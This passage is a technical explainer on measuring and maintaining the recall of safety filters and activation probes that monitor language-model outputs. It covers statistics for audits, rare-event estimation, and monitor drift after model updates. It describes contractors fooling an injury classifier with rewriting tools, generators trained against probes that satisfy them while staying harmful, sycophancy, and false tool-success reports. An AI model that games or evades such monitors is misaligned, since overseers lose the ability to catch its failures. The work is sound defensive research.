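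The resulting thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the filter rejected a sentence even if it estimated only about a 1-in-500 chance of injury. It wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. In a direct check on 5,000 prompts, filtered sentences still won more than 49% of comparisons. A story can continue in many ways, so losing a quarter of the harmless ones matters little. Ziegler and colleagues credit much of their filter's reliability to these strict thresholds and say it is unclear whether other tasks would allow them.

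The team also tried adversarial training, which means finding examples that fool the filter and training on them. They made four filters, adding handwritten examples, paraphrases and software-assisted rewrites one type at a time. They tested all four on 100,033 new continuations of prompts that weren't chosen for being likely to lead to injury. Two people labelled each continuation, and a third settled disagreements. They found 2,447 injuries.

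| Training data | Injuries missed | 95% interval for the miss rate | Harmless sentences rejected | Estimated share of accepted sentences with an injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training set | 2 | 0.01–0.30% | 25.5% | 0.0030% |
| Plus handwritten examples | 3 | 0.03–0.36% | 27.0% | 0.0049% |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 | 0.01–0.30% | 27.8% | 0.0034% |
| Plus software-assisted rewrites | 2 | 0.01–0.30% | 24.5% | 0.0022% |

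The table gives exact binomial intervals calculated from the published counts. Two misses in a test of this size are compatible with true miss rates from 0.01% to 0.30%, a 30-fold range. At a true rate of 0.30%, a filter would miss about seven injuries on average, and would miss two or fewer only 2.5% of the time. At 0.01%, it would miss two or more only 2.5% of the time.

The test shows that all four filters caught at least 99.6% of injuries in this setting. But it can't rank them, because the worst filter missed only one more sentence than the best. If the true miss rates were 2 and 3 in 2,447, we would need about 96,000 injuries per filter, with a separate test set for each, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate this generator produces injuries, that would mean labelling about 3.9 million sentences per filter.

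The last column of the table needed a correction for resampling. With resampling, a prompt that mostly leads to violence still usually produces an accepted sentence, but it rarely does in a test with one continuation per prompt. Ziegler and colleagues therefore generated 100 more continuations for each prompt and weighted its accepted sentence by one over the share that passed. If 5% passed, the sentence counted 20 times.

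For the first filter, the corrected failure rate was 0.0030%, with an interval from 0 to 0.0070%. Without a filter, 2.4% of sentences contained an injury. The team warns that the true uncertainty is probably larger than the interval shows, because the sample could easily have left out a few injuries that the filter missed and that would have very large weights.

### What the team later concluded

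Adversarial training made the filters harder to fool. With the rewriting software, contractors needed 13 minutes on average to fool the first filter and 26 minutes to fool the last. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes.

The team soon became less positive about this result. In September 2022, Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022) that they had fallen well short of their aim, a system that never produced an injury as far as they could tell. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples, and the team regretted the positive tone of its first announcement.

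The filter could also still miss blatant injuries. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting software, a team member produced a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The filter gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury, so it passed even the strict threshold. The sentence ends in a meaningless list of patrol vehicles and secret movements, and the generator would hardly ever write it, so the example is little evidence of the miss rate in ordinary use. But it shows that a filter with two misses in 2,447 can still miss an injury that any reader would catch.

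dmz suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the filter learning telltale signs of the contractors' examples. Contractors often reused a tactic that worked, and most of their examples were borderline, such as a hint that someone had cut a throat the day before. The team had also retrained the filter only once while collecting the software-assisted examples. More frequent retraining might have forced contractors to find new tactics.

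The random test couldn't have detected a modest improvement, because the first filter missed only two injuries. To learn whether new training data reduces misses, a builder should also test at a higher threshold, where there are more misses to compare. Ziegler and colleagues did this, and the four filters still performed about equally well on ordinary outputs.

### What an audit of unflagged outputs can show

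Redwood could count misses because one sentence in 41 contained an injury. Most deployed generators fail far less often. Suppose a generator produces 10 million outputs in a month and the filter flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers confirm that 400 of the flagged outputs are failures. They also check 3,000 random outputs that the filter passed and find no failures.

Finding no failures in 3,000 random checks is very weak evidence that the filter misses few failures. If a share p of the unflagged outputs are failures, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This chance is 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Here the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is about 10,000 of the 9,999,000 unflagged outputs. The audit therefore shows only that recall is at least 400 / 10,400, or about 4%.

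True recall could be far higher, but the audit can't tell. If the filter had missed 400 failures, for a recall of 50%, reviewers would still have had an 89% chance of finding none of them. More checks help slowly:

| Unflagged outputs checked, with no failures found | Failures the filter may have missed | Recall is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10,000 | 4% |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 29% |
| 75,000 | 400 | 50% |
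| 675,000 | 44 | 90% |

At ten seconds each, the labels in the last row take about 1,900 hours. That row applies only if reviewers find no failures, which is unlikely unless recall is well above 90%.

A language model could check the unflagged outputs at lower cost, but its own false alarms would then outnumber the failures. There is a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true share of failures = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

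Here r is the checking model's recall and f is its false positive rate. Suppose a million unflagged outputs contain 40 failures, and the builder believes that r is 90% and f is 0.1%. If both values are right, the model flags about 1,036 outputs and the formula gives 40 failures. If f is really 0.11% but the builder still uses 0.1%, the formula gives about 151. If f is really 0.09%, it gives about minus 71.

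*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a language model to find harm to pregnancies in police crash reports, warns of the same problem. When about one report in a thousand is a true case, the corrected count is meaningless unless the false positive rate is almost zero. It is better to have people read all 1,036 flagged outputs, which removes the false alarms, but the builder still has to know what share of the filter's misses the checking model catches.

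### Sampling by score band

Reviewers can find more misses with the same number of labels if they concentrate on outputs that scored just below the threshold. To avoid counting these outputs too heavily, the builder divides the unflagged outputs into score bands and scales up the results for each band:

missed failures ≈ N₁f₁/n₁ + N₂f₂/n₂ + …

Nₖ is the number of outputs in band k, nₖ the number that reviewers check, and fₖ the number of failures they find. With 3,000 labels, the audit might look like this:

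| Score | Unflagged outputs | Checked | Failures found | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Middle | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 100 |
| Low | 9,889,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The filter caught 400 failures and missed an estimated 300, which gives a recall of 400 / 700, or 57%. This is far more informative than finding no failures in 3,000 random outputs, and it shows that a lower threshold would catch many of the misses.

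The weak point is the lowest band. By the rule of three, 1,000 checks without a failure are consistent with up to about 30,000 failures there, three times the simple audit's limit. Even if all 3,000 checks went to this band, the limit would still be about 10,000. The 57% is a good estimate only if the filter rarely gives failures very low scores, but Feng and colleagues' guard models gave very low scores to insecure code and false claims about tools.

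When scores are informative, sampling by score band can make recall estimates much more precise. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a simulation with a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages. With 60 labels from each of ten score bands, the recall estimates had a spread of 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling. But most of the relevant paragraphs scored above 0.9, so the classifier confidently missed few of them.

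The method in Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) also samples unevenly within each band. It picks some examples with a higher probability, such as those on which the classifier is least certain, and gives each of them a correspondingly lower weight. On a dataset of handwritten digits where the classifier was wrong 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones.

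The gains were smaller on other datasets. On a credit-default dataset, random labelling needed 1.4 times as many labels to match the method. On another set of digits, weighting alone worked better than weighting combined with bands. The authors warn that the method may not help when the scores predict the errors very poorly. The lowest error rate they tested was 0.44%, which is high for a deployed generator's failure rate.

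A builder who uses any of these designs needs to record each output's chance of being selected. Without those records, nobody can calculate the weights later, so the labels are useful for training but not for estimating recall.

### Comparing two independent filters

A second filter can find failures to which the first gave very low scores. Suppose it catches 300 confirmed failures in the same 10 million outputs, and the first filter caught 240 of them. If those 300 are typical of all failures, the first filter's recall is 240 / 300, or 80%. It caught 400 failures, so the total is about 500. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations:

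total failures ≈ (caught by the first × caught by the second) / caught by both

The method assumes that the filters are independent, meaning that the first filter is equally likely to catch a failure whether or not the second catches it. This is rarely true, since blatant threats are easy for both to catch. The overlap is then larger than it would be for independent filters, which makes the recall estimate too high.

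Failures that neither filter can detect are the worst case. Suppose the 10 million outputs also contained 1,000 false tool reports to which both filters gave scores near zero. None of the counts would change, so the builder would still calculate a recall of 80%. True recall would be 400 / 1,500, or 27%.

The second filter should therefore work as differently as possible from the first, so two guard models trained on similar data are a poor pair. For false tool reports, a script could search the tool logs for errors and pick out replies that claim success anyway. User complaints can also serve as a second filter, although users won't report failures they don't notice or failures they like, such as flattery.

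The two filters can also differ too much. If one mostly catches threats and the other mostly catches tool failures, they catch few of the same failures, and the estimate of recall is too low. Estimating recall separately for each kind of failure reduces both errors, but the estimate will be very rough for any kind with fewer than about ten failures caught by both filters.

### Testing on failures that people draw out

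If people provoke 500 failures and the filter catches 450, recall on these failures is probably between 87% and 93%. A random sample would have to be impractically large to give such a narrow interval. But the figure applies only to provoked failures, which may be easier or harder to catch than ordinary ones.

Measured recall will be too high if people mostly provoke blatant failures, as Xu and colleagues' workers did when they started conversations with profanity. It will be too low if people can see the filter's score and keep only examples that pass. Redwood's rewriting software accepted only injuries that the filter had missed, so that filter's miss rate on those examples was 100% by definition. For a fairer test, the people writing prompts shouldn't see the scores, and the builder should keep every failure they produce.

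Automated searches have similar problems. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that optimising prompts to cause a behaviour can find examples too rare to occur in practice. It can also miss behaviours by searching in the wrong place.

These tests work best for measuring recall separately for each kind of failure. The builder can then combine the results, weighting each by that kind's share of the failures in the audit, as described earlier.

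### Estimating how often the generator fails

Another way to measure recall is to estimate how many failures the generator produces in total. If it fails once in 10,000 outputs, 10 million outputs contain about 1,000 failures, and a filter that catches 400 of them has a recall of about 40%.

The most realistic method comes from Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the team ran the same checks on real traffic.

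When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For the kinds of forbidden content that could be compared, it was right 92% of the time. Prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they made earlier models misbehave gave the right direction only 54% of the time. This is good evidence that difficult prompts are a poor guide to rates in ordinary use.

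The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones, which is useful for planning but too rough for measuring recall. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on the fake web searches described earlier, where the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and the real figure was 35.2. If a filter had caught 150 cases in 10 million conversations, its recall would have been 88% based on the predicted rate, but only 4% based on the real one. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which better engineering might reduce.

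Very rare failures may not appear in a simulation at all. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to cause failures and then correcting for the bias.

This correction is called importance sampling, and Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They change the model's activations to make it less safe, collect answers from this version, and calculate

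harm probability ≈ average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under the real model / probability under the unsafe version]

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, and it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

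Testing one answer per prompt can greatly understate how many prompts can produce a harmful answer. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B's single most predictable answer was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 random answers per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Wording also matters, as another model's estimated probability of a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but 19% for one paraphrase. An accurate estimate for a few fixed prompts therefore doesn't give the rate across real traffic.

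*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. The method generates many answers at once and periodically pauses to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to end in a failure. It makes more copies of the answers that seem more likely to fail and drops some of the others, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

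Estimating rates across different inputs is harder, because someone has to specify how often each input occurs. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimating how often very small models produce a particular token on random inputs. They ran about four billion samples to find the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

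Importance sampling worked best, but it has to find inputs that cause the rare output. Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from the model's activations on ordinary inputs, which doesn't require finding such an input. The best of these methods splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 samples give about four billion artificial ones. How well this works depends on how close the two parts are to being independent.

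Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often turns up no examples and returns an estimate of zero, while extrapolation tends to overestimate. They argue that the choice between the two should depend on the consequences of each error. For a safety filter, an overestimate leads to extra checking, while a false zero can hide real misses.

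Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use a small number of queries to forecast the risk from a large number. For each test query, they estimate the probability p that the model shows the behaviour being tested and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that reach a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

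Forecasts about misuse that used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Forecasts of the chance that at least one answer would contain a specific harmful text were less accurate, typically off by about a factor of 20 when based on 1,000 queries. The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 evaluations and without access to the model's internals. But their prompts are artificial strings of tokens, and the results vary considerably with the model used to construct the prompts. They say the probabilities are for comparing models under fixed conditions, not for estimating rates in deployment. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*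 (2026) compares models this way on benchmark questions and finds that models with over 99.9% accuracy still have estimated failure rates that differ by a factor of up to 2.4.

The most direct way to apply these methods to a filter would be to count only the failures it passes. This would estimate the rate of misses without first estimating the total number of failures. Liu, Didier and colleagues' method suits this well because it can reuse the same samples when the definition of the rare event changes, so a builder could compare several thresholds without generating new outputs. However, it needs access to the generator's internals and covers only the prompts the builder chooses. A person should also read every output that counts towards the estimate to confirm that it is a failure, because a judging model's false alarms could easily outnumber the real misses.

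## What happens when the generator changes

A recall estimate applies only to the version of the generator that produced the failures used to measure it. Developers regularly replace or retrain their models, and some train them on the filter's scores. Either change can stop a good filter from working, or make it look worse than it is.

### When recall falls but no more failures get through

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 failures a month and the filter catches 950 of them. An update then removes 90% of the failures the filter catches and none of those it misses. This is plausible because developers often train the generator and the filter on similar examples of bad outputs. The filter now catches 95 failures and misses 50, so its recall falls from 95% to about 66%, although users still see 50 failures a month.

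Another update might leave the old failures alone and add 300 false reports of successful tool calls, of which the filter catches 3:

| | Caught | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| Update removes 90% of catchable failures | 95 | 50 | 66% |
| Update adds 300 false tool reports | 953 | 347 | 73% |

Recall is higher after the update that adds false reports, but users see seven times as many failures. A builder comparing releases should therefore track both recall and missed failures per million outputs.

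The update that removes failures makes the filter less worthwhile. If the filter flags 1,000 acceptable outputs a month, the update raises the number of false alarms per failure caught from about one to more than ten. The builder might then raise the threshold.

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made sycophancy, a neglected kind of failure, much more common. OpenAI believes that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The planned improvements concerned user feedback, memory and fresher data, so a filter's builder could not have known from a list of them to collect examples of flattery.

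### Updates that shift the filter's scores

Updating the generator can also change how the filter scores the same kinds of output. With text filters, the usual cause is a change in style. Perspective, for example, raised far more false alarms on GPT-4's output than on GPT-3.5's. The effect also depends on the filter. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) measured how often adding retrieved documents to the context changed a guard model's verdict on answers from eight generators. Verdicts changed least often on Gemma-7B's answers when the guard was either of two versions of Llama Guard, but most often on those answers when the guard was gpt-oss-20b.

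Probes are more vulnerable to updates, because an update can rearrange the activations they read even if the text hardly changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models and retested them without retraining after 12 kinds of update. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43 to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, but in only 1 to 3% after quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save memory. New probes trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the loss, so the information was still there but the old probes misread it.

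A stable AUROC doesn't guarantee that the threshold still works. If an update lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking and AUROC stay the same, but fewer failures reach the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, made 18 comparisons between successive public versions of open models. Their probes read users' prompts, with a threshold set to give a 1% false positive rate on the older version. AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, but the false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons, once rising from 1.0% to 15.1%. In another, the update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, the false positive rate fell by more than 90% and recall dropped from 74% to 37%.

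Most of the increases occurred between a base model, trained only to predict text, and its first instruction-tuned version. That step is a bigger change than most product updates. Among eight updates to models that were already instruction-tuned, only two changed the false positive rate by a factor of two or more.

The repair can take little work. In the nine comparisons of their first test phase, Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold using their scores. This brought the average false positive rate back to within 4% of its target without new labels. However, the stored prompts must be harmless. With 1,000 of them, a 1% threshold depends on about the ten highest scores. When ten of the prompts were harmful and chosen for their high scores, the reset probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

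Duan proposes a different repair, which maps the new activations back into the space the old probe was trained on. It succeeded in all 111 cases that needed it, though this only required recovering half the lost AUROC or reaching 0.70. Shire and Kim tried two such mappings, and one left the false positive rate well off target in all 27 tests. A builder who uses this repair should still reset the threshold afterwards.

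### Training a generator on a filter's scores

In reinforcement learning, the generator writes several answers, each answer gets a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more likely. If the reward is for a low filter score, a failure that the filter misses gets the same reward as a good answer. Training therefore reduces the failures that the filter catches, but it may leave the missed ones as common as before, as in the example where recall fell to 66%, or it may make them more common. In that case, the filter flags fewer outputs, which looks like progress, but more failures reach users.

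*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied the same problem with models that score the general quality of answers, using a fixed model in place of human judges. The fixed model's score first rose as training moved the generator away from its starting point, then declined, according to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026).

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, an early study of toxicity, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found a related gap between automatic scores and human judgment. They removed training documents that Perspective scored as toxic, filtered outputs with a separate classifier, and steered the model's activations, without using reinforcement learning. With all three methods, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt scored above 0.5 on Perspective fell from 44% to 1%.

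Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen. But after the strongest interventions, most of the continuations that Perspective still scored as very toxic were false alarms, at least partly because fewer continuations were actually toxic. With the most heavily filtered training data, 30% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Pushing the score down further might mostly have removed harmless text about gay people. Heavy filtering had already made the model worse at predicting text, especially text about minority groups.

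Newer experiments train generators against fixed classifiers. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) took two open models that readily answered harmful requests and trained them to satisfy probes for harmfulness. When the probes stayed fixed, the models satisfied them completely, yet a separate harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept updating the probes during training, harmfulness fell substantially. The updates reused the same labelled examples, run through the current version of the model.

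New probes trained on the finished models detected harmful answers about as well as probes on the original models, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90. This suggests that a builder can replace a probe that training has made useless. However, many of the less harmful models' answers to harmful requests were disrupted text, which is a serious flaw.

A fixed classifier doesn't always fail as a reward. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two open models using Jev, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that an answer is harmful. A guard model not used in training checked the answers. In the main run on Llama-3.1-8B, harmful answers that Jev confidently accepted fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all answers to harmful prompts. This percentage fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, though the change was statistically clear in only seven. In most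 comparisons, however, these answers made up a growing share of the harmful answers that remained, so Jev's recall would look worse even though fewer of them got through.

The form of the reward mattered a lot. When Lee and colleagues gave full reward to any answer with a harm probability below 50% and none to the rest, confidently accepted harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. The attack success rate on a standard benchmark still fell from 29% to about 16%, so a developer who ran only that benchmark would have approved the new model.

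These figures depend on the guard model's judgment, which was often wrong. People checked a sample from two runs that used the probability reward. Of the answers that the guard model objected to and Jev confidently accepted, they judged only 13% to be harmful. Nobody did this check for the all-or-nothing reward, so the size of that increase is uncertain.

Testing with a filter that wasn't used in training is still worthwhile. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for an image generator, with Q16 as the separate filter, and reports that the method still outperformed an existing one. But different filters can share weaknesses. The human raters in Lee and colleagues' study found ten harmful answers that Jev had confidently accepted, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them. People therefore need to read some of the accepted answers too.

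### Boundary Guidance

*Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025) argues that training a generator to avoid being flagged often moves its outputs close to the filter's threshold, where filters make many of their mistakes. Their method, Boundary Guidance, trains the generator to avoid outputs that the filter finds hard to judge.

They start from the value of an output to the user and society. Let t be the filter's estimate of the probability that the output is unsafe, u its usefulness, and λ the cost of blocking a safe output. The expected value is

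- u − t if the system shows the output
- −λ(1 − t) if the filter blocks it

For a given usefulness, this value falls as t approaches the threshold from below and rises again above it. Clearly safe outputs reach the user and clearly unsafe ones get blocked, while borderline outputs risk a mistake either way. The training reward is

- R = u − t if t is below 0.5
- R = u + t if t is 0.5 or more

where u comes from a model trained on human preferences.

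This reward doesn't quite match the argument. With λ = 1, the value of a blocked output is t − 1, but the reward is u + t. Taken literally, a blatantly unsafe output (t = 1) earns one point more than an equally useful safe one (t = 0). Ball and Haupt also tested a version without the usefulness score, where the reward is −t when t is below 0.5 and −(1 − t) when t is above it. That version gives both extremes a reward of zero and penalizes only the outputs between them.

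They trained four open models with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then rated the answers that users would see, including refusals added by the filter, on 1,000 new prompts. The scale was 1 to 4 for helpfulness and 0 to 3 for harmfulness:

| Generator | Helpfulness before | With both signals | Filter only | Harmfulness before | With both signals | Filter only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 | 2.26 | 1.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
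| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.80 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Harmfulness fell in every case, and helpfulness mostly held steady. The exception was the smallest model, which learned to refuse nearly everything when trained on the filter's score alone. The three larger models did about as well without the usefulness score as with it.

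Ball and Haupt also tried rewarding openly unsafe answers to unsafe requests, expecting the filter to catch them more easily, but this backfired. With the largest model, the filter blocked 305 answers instead of 33, yet harmfulness still rose from 0.14 to 0.27.

The main results are promising, but they don't show that avoiding borderline outputs caused the improvement. Ball and Haupt compared their models with the originals, not with models trained simply to get low filter scores. Lee and colleagues used a probability reward of that simpler type, which also reduced harm.

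Boundary Guidance also can't correct failures that the filter confidently accepts. An unsafe output with t = 0.02 gets the same reward as an equally useful safe output with the same score. Such failures can be common. On one set of human-labelled answers, Jev confidently accepted 11% of the harmful ones before any training.

### A maintenance routine

The builder should store a fixed set of user messages as well as labelled outputs. A text filter gives a stored output the same score whichever generator is in use, so stored outputs can test a new filter but not a new generator. To test a new generator, the builder has to run it on the stored messages and score its answers. If the filter is a probe, the builder also has to run the stored conversations through the new generator, because their activations will have changed.

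The regression test should contain every known kind of failure, especially failures that an earlier filter missed, and acceptable outputs that the filter wrongly flagged. Failures that the current generator no longer produces should stay in, because a later update may bring them back. None of these examples should go into training. *RADE* (2026) recommends adding a fresh test set for each update and counting the cases whose outcome changed. If a new filter catches 30 failures that the old one missed and misses 30 that the old one caught, recall is unchanged, but someone should read all 60 cases.

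At each release of the generator, the builder can then:

1. Run the old and new generators on the same 100,000 messages and compare how many outputs the filter flags. At a rate of 0.05%, a doubling would take the count from about 50 to 100. With only 10,000 messages it would go from 5 to 10, which could be chance.
2. Read the flagged outputs and, if the false positive rate has changed, reset the threshold on the new generator's acceptable outputs.
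3. Have people draw failures of each kind out of the new generator and measure recall at the new threshold. With 50 examples per kind, a fall from 45 caught to 35 is probably real, but a fall to 41 could easily be chance.
4. Audit a sample of unflagged outputs and estimate the number of missed failures per million.
5. Ask what changed in the generator's training, and let a small group of users try it before the full release. After the sycophancy problem, OpenAI said it would add such a trial for some models, test for sycophancy, and allow behavior problems to block a release.

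Between releases, changes in the filter's scores can show where new labels would be useful:

| Change in scores | What to do |
|---|---|
| More outputs above the threshold | Label about 100 of them to see whether failures or false alarms have increased |
| Fewer outputs above the threshold | Draw out new failures, to learn whether the generator improved or the filter is missing more |
| More outputs just below the threshold | Label a sample of them |
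| Many missing or identical scores | Look for a software fault |
| No change | Continue the regular audits, since the filter may give a new failure kind very low scores |

Automatic alarms need to be used carefully. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a monitor that compares the distribution of recent scores with a stored reference. It detected 87% of artificial changes, typically within about 40 texts. Most of these changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, so the result doesn't show that the monitor can detect a loss of accuracy. On mixed traffic, it raised 5.4 times as many false alarms until Leong recalibrated it. Counting the texts flagged at the filter's actual threshold is simpler and more relevant than monitoring the score distribution.

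Leong also reports that when three reasoning models had only 16 tokens to give a safety score, none returned a valid score in 100 attempts. Software that replaces an empty answer with a default score would hide this failure, so the builder should count empty answers as errors.

Resetting the threshold is the first repair to try. The builder should retrain the filter if recall on some kind of failure is still clearly lower afterwards, if a new kind has appeared, or if the generator has trained on the filter's scores. Probes take little enough compute to retrain after every fine-tuning of the generator, and the builder can reuse the old labelled examples. Retraining is less urgent if overall recall has fallen but missed failures per million have not risen.

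A retrained filter needs a new threshold because its scores may no longer mean the same thing. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) describes a way to convert each new version's scores into false positive rates, using only acceptable examples, so other software can keep its existing thresholds.

A vendor may also update a ready-made filter. When Jev's developer released a new version, Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 stored examples for 14 cents and found that the two versions agreed on at least 98% of verdicts in each dataset. They kept their confidence threshold of 0.93 because it still met their accuracy target. Choosing the threshold again from the same 100 calibration examples would have lowered it to 0.86 because of just one or two of them.
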